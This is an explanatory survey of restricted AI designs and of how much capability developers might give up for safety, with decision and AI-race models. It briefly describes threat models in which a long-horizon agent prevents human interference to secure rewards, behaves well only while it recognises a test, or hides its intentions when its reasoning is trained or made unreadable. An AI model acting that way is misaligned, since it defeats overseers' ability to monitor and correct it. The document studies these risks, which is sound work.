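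*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The proof groups all possible Predictors by training loss, which measures how far their answers depart from the ideal ones. The chance is at most *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is a thousand, the chance is at most one in a million.

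The proof is short algebra, so the case for safety depends on whether *R* and *C* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that supervises a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 critical moments with each of 100 users to cause such harm. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They stress that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence, which would be a poor assumption because one flaw in a neural network can cause thousands of similar errors. They acknowledge that nobody can compute *R* or *C* in practice. Experiments could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding enough dangerous Predictors, but could not confirm it on their own.

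The argument covers only hidden goals inside the Predictor, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that someone builds around it. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) adds that honesty is only one of the values people want in an AI system. What honesty requires also depends on a speaker's social role, and the role of AI systems is still unsettled.

Estimates of the capability loss differ widely. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, meaning that within the design, a more accurate Predictor is also safer. This does not show that a Scientist AI would cost no more than an unrestricted system that does the same work. In an interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio says he thinks agents built on such a Predictor might even be more capable. The critics mentioned in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows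 how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), which accompanies the interview, worry that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because matching the leading models is so expensive and those models improve so fast.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a non-agentic system need not lose to more active ones, because the scaffold can search, query databases and run code, as long as the results are used only to improve the answer at hand. The proof would not cover a Predictor that was itself trained on the effects of its actions. The design therefore gives up whatever capability that training would have added, plus the useful answers that the scaffold withholds.

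No one has measured either part. The 2026 paper describes what sorting facts from claims has to achieve but doesn't give a finished method, and it leaves experiments to future work. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### Barring a dangerous combination of abilities

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would let developers build many kinds of powerful AI as long as no system combines high autonomy, broad generality and high capability. He would allow a self-driving car, which is autonomous and skilled but does only one thing, and a chatbot that can discuss almost anything but responds only when prompted. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he calls such systems Tool AI and argues that they can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". He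 thinks developers should not build systems with all three properties until they can guarantee that those systems are secure.

The excluded systems are those that could replace a person across most kinds of work without supervision. Aguirre sees that ability as the source of the danger, since a system that can do everything people do could operate without them. That ability is also much of what companies hope to sell. A firm could still use a general adviser alongside autonomous tools for particular jobs, but its staff would have to connect them. Aguirre supports his estimate of how much people would keep with examples, and nobody has tested it by comparing the same work with and without the excluded systems.

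In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose instead that governments bar developers from building sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. Such an agent could have reason to secure its future rewards by preventing people from interfering. Safety tests might not reveal this, because an agent that recognised a test could behave well until it was over.

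Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise rewards. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ to the power of *t*, where γ is a number below 1. A lower γ shortens the system's planning horizon. A reward 50 steps away keeps 95% of its value when γ is 0.999, but only about 0.5% when γ is 0.9. At the lower value, the system gains almost nothing from seizing power now to get a reward 50 steps later.

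For the same reason, a short-horizon system has no incentive to do useful work whose benefits come late, such as training staff, maintaining equipment or starting an experiment that produces results at step 50. People can make up for some of this by planning the project themselves and giving the system a week's work at a time.

The capability lost to a fixed limit on planning horizon would probably grow as models improve. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. In 2025 it found that the length of task leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months. If models can manage one-hour tasks, an eight-hour limit would take away no capability at first. At that pace, they would reach the limit after 21 months, and after another 21 months they could handle tasks eight times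 as long as it allows. Task length is only a rough proxy for planning horizon, and Cohen, Kolt and colleagues do not propose a limit in hours.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Current models already work under one such restriction, though mostly by habit. Before answering a hard question, they write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language. Developers can read these steps and may find, for example, a plan to cheat on a test. A model that reasoned entirely in internal numbers would not leave such a record.

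Text may be an inefficient medium for reasoning. A model that picks each word fragment from a vocabulary of 100,000 passes on at most about 17 bits of information per step. An internal state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. These are upper limits, and the extra capacity may not be very useful.

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, trained GPT-2, a language model far smaller than those in use today, to feed its internal state back to itself instead of writing out every reasoning step. On a logic test that requires searching through many connections, accuracy rose from 77.5% with written reasoning to 97.0%, and the model generated less than a third as many steps. On school mathematics, accuracy fell from 42.9% to 34.1%.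 Restricting this model to readable reasoning therefore reduced its accuracy on the logic test but improved it on mathematics.

OpenAI has described two further things developers may give up to keep models easy to monitor. Training a model's written reasoning directly, for instance to make it more polite or to remove objectionable thoughts, may make the text a worse guide to what the model will do. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) suggests that developers may have to forgo such training and accept what it calls a "monitorability tax". *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang et al., 2025) found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more total computation to do the same work, which is an efficiency gap.

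When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it said it could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or please users if it wanted to use the text for monitoring. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations recommended that developers measure how readable their models' reasoning is and consider this when choosing training methods and architectures. The recommendation did not bind any company to give up a more capable model whose reasoning nobody could read.

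### Do tools lose to agents?

Gwern's essay is the best-known argument that designs without autonomy will not last. It has four premises:

1. People want results more than advice, and agents deliver results.
2. As AI gets faster, a person who has to approve each step takes up more and more of the total time.
3. Agents also become more intelligent, because they learn by acting and choose their own data and computation.
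4. People who use agents therefore outcompete people who use tools, and others switch unless agents are considerably worse in some other way.

The second premise follows from Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. Suppose an AI system works for nine hours and a person then checks the result for one. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its part takes about five minutes, but the whole job still takes about 65. The job is then only about nine times faster than before, and removing the check would make it about 12 times faster again. Gwern gives the example of high-speed share trading, where a firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can never become more than twice as fast, however fast its software gets.

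Gwern's evidence for the third premise comes from statistics and machine learning, where a learner that chooses its own examples may need far fewer of them. Suppose a chemist wants to find a material's melting point to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing random temperatures would take on the order of 1,000 attempts. Testing the midpoint, then the midpoint of the remaining half, and so on, takes about ten. Another example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games and became superhuman only after it played against itself.

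A short proof also shows that the best agent can do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. It does not establish how large the advantage is, and on some tasks the advantage could be zero. Gwern grants that agents are harder to build and may need much more computation to train.

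Events in 2025 and 2026 mostly support the first premise. Anthropic said in December 2025 that Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, had reached annualised revenue of $1 billion six months after its general release. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI companies build agents because their users want them. Fortune (2026) quotes Bengio on why companies were investing heavily in agents: "That's where they can make the fast buck." But tools are still widely used. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and most of that use is asking questions and requesting text.

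Agents have also done well on research benchmarks. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, gave a Google research agent 107 problems from recent publications on AI and related fields. It improved on the best human result in 86 of them, by 25.2% on average. This shows how much an agent can do without human involvement, but measuring the value of autonomy would require a comparison with human researchers using the same model as an adviser.

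There is better evidence that learning by acting improves a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had trained a language model by letting it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. Its score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model had already learned from a large body of fixed text, so both stages of training contributed to the result.

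This result supports the third premise but weakens the conclusion for some designs. DeepSeek's model learned by trial and error, yet a user can run it as a system that only answers questions. An oracle can therefore keep much of the benefit of agent-like training and give up only the freedom to act afterwards. The conclusion applies more strongly to Scientist AI, because its restriction applies to training. Its rules might allow rewards for correct answers to fixed problems, but they exclude rewards for success in the outside world.

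The fourth premise depends on how much competition there is and whether anyone limits it. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the spread of agents, though he expects the pressure towards them to persist. His argument is therefore strong evidence that restricted designs are less capable and that users who are free to choose will often avoid them.

### Benefits that may not need autonomy

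Supporters of restricted designs reply that many of the largest benefits come from knowledge. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and biologists do the rest. Amdahl's law matters much less here than in software. If an experiment takes six weeks, waiting an hour for a scientist to approve it adds about 0.1% to the time, however fast the AI becomes.

However, medical research needs more than single answers. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, argues that progress depends on linking hypotheses, experiments and revised hypotheses in a continuous loop. A computer can check thousands of candidate solutions in mathematics at almost no cost, but each test in biology is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so the AI has to reason over days or months and learn from sparse results. Under Zitnik's proposal, scientists still choose which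 experiments to pursue, while the AI reviews the hypotheses and records which result bears on which hypothesis.

That arrangement would suit a question-answering system with a good memory, and perhaps Scientist AI with a suitable scaffold. It would be less suitable for a system with a strict limit on long-term reasoning. Medicine may therefore not need an AI that acts on its own, but it probably needs one that can follow a line of research for months. The reply also works only where experiments are slow. As laboratories automate, human approval will take up a larger share of the time, and the advantage of agents will grow.

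Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, accepts part of the reply. He thinks narrow systems, less agentic systems and systems with shorter-term goals could in principle provide many of the benefits of more dangerous ones. But he guesses that the trade-offs "will bite harder" than supporters of strategies like Aguirre's tend to hope, and he warns advocates of restraint against playing them down. The commercial success of coding agents suggests he is right about software, while the evidence from medicine is more mixed.

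### The designs in order of likely loss

The table below ranks the designs by how much each gives up compared with an unrestricted system. The middle rows are close and could easily change places. Scientist AI comes last because its Predictor, used alone, has the limits of a question-answering system and also gives up some kinds of training. A good scaffold would move it up the table, as would the accuracy gains LawZero expects.

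| Design | What people mainly give up | Likely loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | Faster or more compact forms of reasoning | Small at present, but could grow | Measurement, partly on very small models |
| Task-directed AI | Open-ended jobs and rare, extreme solutions | Small for routine work, large for breakthroughs | Argument |
| No powerful long-term planners | Projects that one system plans over months or years | Moderate, and growing as AI improves | Argument |
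| Many narrow services | Work that crosses several fields | Moderate | Mostly argument, with benchmark results for one specialised model |
| No combination of autonomy, generality and high capability | Unsupervised systems that can do most kinds of work | Moderate to large | Argument |
| Question answering only | Any action after the answer | Small where the answer is the product, large elsewhere | Measurement for the loss of search and code, argument for the rest |
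| Scientist AI, Predictor alone | Action, training on real-world effects, and withheld answers | Large but very uncertain | Argument |

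## How much loss a single careful decision-maker should accept

Suppose the leading developers and their governments coordinate perfectly. They decide as one, keep every promise and agree on how large the risks are, which members of a real group seldom would. Premise 3 then concerns a single decision-maker weighing a loss of capability against a lower chance of catastrophe. The group can give up capability permanently, by settling on a restricted design, or temporarily, by waiting until the unrestricted system is safer. These two losses need different calculations.

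### Giving up capability for good

Count today's world as zero. An unrestricted system would add a benefit of 1, but it brings a catastrophe with probability *p*. A restricted design adds a smaller benefit *f* and brings a catastrophe with a lower probability *q*. A catastrophe also costs people the world they already have. Call the value of that world *L*, measured in the same units as the benefit. The group should choose the restricted design when

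*f*(1 − *q*) − *qL* > (1 − *p*) − *pL*

Take *p* = 0.30 and *q* = 0.02. The condition becomes *f* > (0.70 − 0.28*L*) / 0.98, which gives these thresholds:

| Value of the present world (*L*) | Smallest benefit the group should accept (*f*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.14 |
| 2.15 | 0.10 |
| 2.5 or more | 0 |

If a catastrophe means losing only the benefits of AI, the group should give up at most 29% of them. A tenfold loss becomes acceptable once *L* passes about 2.15. At *L* = 5, the group should accept a restricted design with no benefit, which amounts to going without advanced AI.

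These probabilities are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If the unrestricted system's risk *p* is 5% instead of 30%, a tenfold loss is acceptable only when *L* exceeds about 28. If *p* is 30% but the restricted design has a risk of 15%, *L* has to exceed 4.1.

The benefit *f* also need not fall in proportion to capability. Suppose a system with a tenth of the capability can still find most of the new drugs and teach most of the pupils, and this gives three quarters of the benefit. The group should then accept it even if *L* is zero. But if most of the benefit would come from a cure for ageing that only the unrestricted system could find, a small loss of capability might remove nearly all of it. How much capability the group should give up therefore depends on how much of the present world is at stake and on whether the early gains in capability bring most of the benefit.

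### What the present world is worth

Economists have tried to estimate something like *L* from the way people trade income against danger. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year it runs. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 on standard estimates, roughly six times an average person's annual consumption. The expected loss from running the AI for another year is therefore equivalent to 6% of consumption, while the gain is 10%. As people get richer, they value staying alive more, and they should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

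How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare, and people run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, welfare has an upper limit however high income rises, and people stop after 4.5 years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the AI carries a 2% risk each year, they should never start it under either value of γ. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

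Jones also calculates the largest one-off extinction risk a society should accept for AI when its economy could otherwise keep growing at 2% a year.

| What the AI brings | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited wealth at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, unlimited wealth raises a person's welfare only from 6 to 7 on Jones's scale. The benefit is 1 and *L* is 6, so a group facing a 30% risk should take the restricted design however little it offers. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extends Jones's model to include growth without AI and pauses for safety work, and finds that non-AI growth weakens the case for accepting high risks.

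Longer lives change the result a great deal, because their value is not capped in the way that the benefit of extra income is. If an AI might kill people but would also postpone their deaths, both the gain and the loss are years of life. Bostrom (2026) takes this reasoning furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comparing building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it at once then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

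In the first calculation, the benefit is 1,360 extra years and the present world is worth 40 years, so *L* is only about 0.03. A group that counted every year of life equally would reject a tenfold loss. It would want a restricted design to deliver about 71% of the extra years, or about 960.

That result depends heavily on counting distant centuries at full value. If people discount each later year by 3%, *L* is about 1.3 under the same assumptions, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. Bostrom also says that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. A later version of his model accounts for this reluctance, using a fairly mild degree of caution drawn from health economics.

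Other objections concern what the calculation leaves out. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit argued that people now alive also want their children to live happily and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, but said he was working out one strand of a complex moral view and would not endorse that strand as the whole view. Another participant pointed out that AI could do worse than kill everyone, such as by leaving most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls it. If a catastrophe would on average be as bad as success would be good, *L* is 1 and the group should go without AI when the risk exceeds 50%.

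Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is 5% to 10% of income each year, without accounting for how effectively the spending reduces the risk. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States faced a death risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP.

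Jones then builds a fuller model, whose baseline case assumes that AI carries a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present population, the best share rises to 29.5%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average is 8.1%, although in a third of them it is best to spend nothing.

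These larger figures are hard to reconcile with Jones's inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 draft seems to compare one year of costs with the effect of ten years of spending. The simpler calculation does not have this problem, and it supports a large sacrifice to remove a 1% risk, provided that the sacrifice does remove it.

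Neither calculation depends on counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They think the argument from future generations is too demanding for a democracy to act on, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

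### Giving up time

The group may be able to use restricted systems while researchers make the unrestricted one safer, then launch that one later. This would delay the unrestricted system's benefits, and some of the people who would have received them would die waiting.

Let *p*(*t*) be the chance of a catastrophe if the group launches after *t* years. Let *h* be the *background risk*, the yearly chance that death or some other disaster comes first. The group wants the largest possible value of

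(1 − *p*(*t*)) × e^(−*ht*)

which is the chance of surviving the launch multiplied by the chance of lasting until then. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

−*p*′(*t*) / (1 − *p*(*t*)) > *h*

The left side is the yearly fall in the risk, divided by the present chance of a safe launch. If the risk is 30% and falls by two percentage points in a year, the left side is 2/70, or about 2.9%, so the group should wait unless the background risk exceeds that. Binder (2021) used an early version of this rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

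Suppose the risk starts at 30% and follows *p*(*t*) = 0.3e^(−*t*/5), so that each year of safety work removes about 18% of what remains.

| Background risk (*h*) | What it stands for | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | Existential disasters other than AI | 20.5 years | 0.5% |
| 0.75% a year | The share of people who die each year | 10.6 years | 3.6% |
| 2.5% a year | Bostrom's assumed death rate | 5.0 years | 11% |
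| 3.75% a year | The 0.75% death rate plus a 3% discount rate | 3.2 years | 16% |

At a discount rate of 3%, people value a benefit 3% less for each year they wait for it. In this model, the discount rate works exactly like a higher death rate, and it cuts the best wait from 10.6 years to 3.2.

The group does not need to get the launch date exactly right. With a background risk of 0.75%, launching immediately scores 0.70, waiting five years scores 0.86, and waiting the best length of time scores 0.89. By 20 years, the score is back down to 0.86. A group that could hold together for only five years would therefore still get most of the gain from waiting.

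The best wait before launch is longest when safety work proceeds at an intermediate speed. If the remaining risk falls by 63% a year, the work is soon done and the best wait is under four years. If it falls by 5% a year, the best wait is nearly 17 years. If it falls by only 1% a year, the group should launch at once, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the gain in safety.

### Short delays for people alive today

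Bostrom's timing model closely resembles this one, but it also counts the ordinary years that people live before the launch and gives them a small risk of death afterwards. With the same falling risk, his formula gives a best wait of about 5.1 years. He finds that long waits are best only when the starting risk is very high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. Otherwise the best delay is usually a few years at most, and often zero.

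Much of the disagreement comes from Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, which he gets by dividing one by the 40 years that an average person has left. Carlsmith uses 0.75%, from roughly 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, and thinks Bostrom's figure is too high by enough to matter. For delays of a few years, Carlsmith has the better estimate. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most of the risk of dying comes late in life, and the only lives lost to a short delay are those of people who die during it. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out at just under 0.8% a year. Using Carlsmith's rate in Bostrom's formula raises the best wait from 5.1 years to about 11.

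Discounting has the opposite effect in Bostrom's basic model from the one in the table. A 3% rate slightly lengthens the best wait, from 5.1 years to 5.7. Bostrom also counts the years before launch as valuable, and discounting reduces the value of the next few decades, which a failed launch would destroy, much less than the value of the distant centuries that success mainly adds. The effect reverses if life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer, because impatient people then want the better life to begin sooner. If each year after superintelligence is ten times as good as a year now, the same discount rate cuts the best wait from 5.0 years to 1.9.

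Bostrom also doubts that safety work makes steady progress. Researchers have to practise on weaker systems until the most capable one exists, when they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. He expects weeks or months of very fast progress at that point, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. A year of delay would therefore improve safety most if it came just after the system became available and before anyone deployed it widely. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then take time before deploying it widely.

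Carlsmith points out a drawback of this timing, which is that the world may be more dangerous by then, for instance because AI has made biological weapons easier to build. This is one argument for taking any pause earlier. Bostrom finds that if the death rate doubles once near-superintelligent systems exist, the best pause gets slightly shorter.

A fixed launch date is also worse than a rule that responds to evidence. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a 5% or an 80% risk, so the average risk is 42.5%. The system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk. If it passes, the group should think it 83% likely that the risk is 5%, and the average falls to 18%, although nobody has made the system safer. In Bostrom's version, which has seven possible risk levels and repeated tests, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to hold back if it keeps failing.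 Tests improve the outcome only if the group lets the results change its decision.

Even a unified group has to decide how much weight to give each person's death. Someone aged 85 loses far more from a ten-year delay than someone aged 20, and a person in misery has less to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom therefore argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch date. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. Bostrom finds that the best launch date is earlier than the default one in many scenarios, but he says that his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself.

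### Longer delays for future generations

Bostrom's 2026 calculation leaves out everyone who is not yet alive. His earlier *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) focused on them. He estimated that if people could one day settle the surrounding galaxies, each second of delay in settling them would lose the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades uses up a tiny fraction of that time. He concluded that, for someone who wants the greatest total of happy lives, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Existential risk is the chance of an event that wipes out humanity or permanently and drastically limits what it can become.

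That comparison corresponds to a background risk of about one in a billion a year. With the falling risk used above, the best wait would be about 90 years, not millions, because by then so little of that risk remains that even this patient group gains nothing by waiting longer. A more realistic group would also worry about nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If these carry an existential risk of 0.1% a year, and safe superintelligence would end it, the best wait is the 20.5 years in the table.

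Carlsmith combines the two perspectives in an idealised world where a slowdown works perfectly, ends when it should, and has no side effects. He estimates that even if safe superintelligence would end both ordinary death and other existential risks, each year of further delay would need to cut the risk from AI by only about 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this for some years, though maybe not for decades, and he expects a wise and well-coordinated civilisation to hold back for at least several years.

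The two ends of Carlsmith's range can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the risk is 30% and safety work lowers it by 0.3 percentage points a year. A group that cares about the survival of people now alive should launch, because waiting a year is justified only if the risk falls by about 0.5 points. For a group that cares about humanity's long-term survival, a fall of about 0.07 points is enough, so it should wait. Carlsmith's conclusion holds for both groups if safety work makes fast progress at first, but if progress is slow, it depends on giving weight to future people. His figures for the pace of progress are judgements, and nobody has measured how much a year of research reduces the risk.

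In Jones's work, concern for the future can either lower or raise the risk worth accepting. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable one-off risk falls towards zero as people put more weight on the future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation lives longer too. But Jones's calculation compares using the AI now with never using it. A society that can wait for a safer version loses very few of those extra years of life, and Jones says that delay may be best while the risk can still come down.

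The same reasoning counts against a permanent loss. A restricted design that permanently held humanity to a tenth of its potential would come close to meeting Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith also thinks permanently losing the main benefits of superintelligence could be catastrophic, and sees restricted systems as a stage on the way to something better. Someone who cares mostly about the distant future therefore has strong reasons to accept a restricted design for several decades, but much weaker reasons to accept it permanently.

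### When the wait should end

Researchers may not be able to remove all of the risk. Suppose 10 of the 30 percentage points never go away, while the other 20 shrink at the same rate as before. With a background risk of 0.75%, the best wait is then about nine years, close to the earlier figure, but the group accepts a 13% risk at launch instead of 3.6%. At that risk, the group should also repeat the first calculation. With *p* at 0.13 and *q* still at 0.02, a restricted design that brings a tenth of the benefit is the better permanent choice if *L* is above about 7.

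The background risk can also change. If new weapons raise the yearly chance of an existential disaster from 0.1% to 1%, the best wait falls from 20.5 years to about nine. Carlsmith names this possibility as his biggest doubt about a long slowdown. But *h* should include only the risk that superintelligence would remove, and he expects that the years after it arrives could still be dangerous. If superintelligence would prevent only half of these disasters, the group should count only 0.5% a year.

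Restricted systems can lengthen the best wait by making it less harmful. If they helped doctors halve the 0.75% yearly death rate, the best wait in the example would rise from 10.6 years to 14. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing, or even the expectation of having them soon, would justify a much longer delay. But he thinks early AI is unlikely to cut death rates quickly, because new medicines need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world.

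Some supporters of a pause want a formal proof of safety, or near-unanimous agreement among experts, before anyone proceeds. Carlsmith objects that such high standards don't account for what happens in the meantime. In the example with a 0.75% death rate, reducing the risk to one in 10,000 takes 40 years and gives a score of 0.74, barely better than the 0.70 from launching at once. Reaching one in a million takes 63 years and lowers the score to 0.62. For a group that counts only existential risks of 0.1% a year, the one-in-10,000 standard lowers the score much less, to 0.96 from a best possible 0.97.

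A group can also keep postponing a launch that it intends to make. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. On each planned date the danger is immediate and the benefits are distant, so the group postpones again. This could happen even if everyone's preferences stay consistent, because the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer another few decades of safety work, and by the time those decades have passed, others like them have taken over. Bostrom expects competition would normally prevent this, and worries more about a single international body with broad control over the timing. A perfectly coordinated group faces no such competition, so it would have to agree in advance which test results or what rate of progress would end the wait.

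## What competition does to the choice

A coordinated group only has to weigh its loss of capability against the danger. When its members decide separately, each also has to consider who will get ahead if it gives up capability. They may end up with far less safety, even if they value it as much as before and agree on the size of the risk.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

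A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's *enmity*, or how much it minds losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It stays behind as long as

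(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the highest safety the leader can sustain is 0.4, which means at least a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, that maximum falls to 0.2. Safety can also be lower than the maximum. At an enmity of 0.5, if the runner-up cuts its own safety to 0.1, the leader can't go above 0.3.

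If the two teams could make a binding agreement, both would choose full safety. The leader would still win, and its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, while the runner-up's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. Without a binding agreement, they wouldn't both choose full safety, because if the leader did, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.8, which is worth more to it than the 0.5 it would get by staying behind.

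Bova and colleagues study lowering enmity by having every team pledge to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose both teams pledge half and value a donated dollar at 80% of a dollar they keep. In the example with an enmity of 0.5, the pledge has the same effect on their choices as lowering enmity to 0.28, so the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader's payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65, even though it gives away half its winnings. These gains depend on the teams believing that the winner will donate as promised.

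### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is high, teams differ a lot in capability, so a team gains relatively little by cutting safety. The table applies their formulas to a race with µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
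|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes all three cases more dangerous here. A team's own safety matters only if it wins, and one team among five probably won't. Each team therefore expects to lose less by cutting safety, while a win is still worth just as much. When teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

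Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another, but their formulas only partly support this. Teams that know nothing are always safest, but in this example teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only about themselves. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects, one of which is that states compete less when they discover they are far apart. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises an earlier version of that work as finding that openness usually reduces risk, except in a fiercely competitive race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. A requirement to reveal capabilities is therefore not a good reason to avoid an agreement, except perhaps in the most competitive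 races.

The risk depends heavily on how much capability a team must give up for safety. If µ rises from 1 to 10, a team that chooses full safety gives up at most a tenth of the range of capabilities instead of all of it. With five teams that have full information, the risk falls from 67% to 12%, even though the teams are just as hostile and have signed no agreement. This supports Christiano's view that technical work to reduce a capability loss can partly substitute for coordination.

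A newer model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), has firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, when the same total resources are spread across more firms, the firms put more of them into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they all think reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

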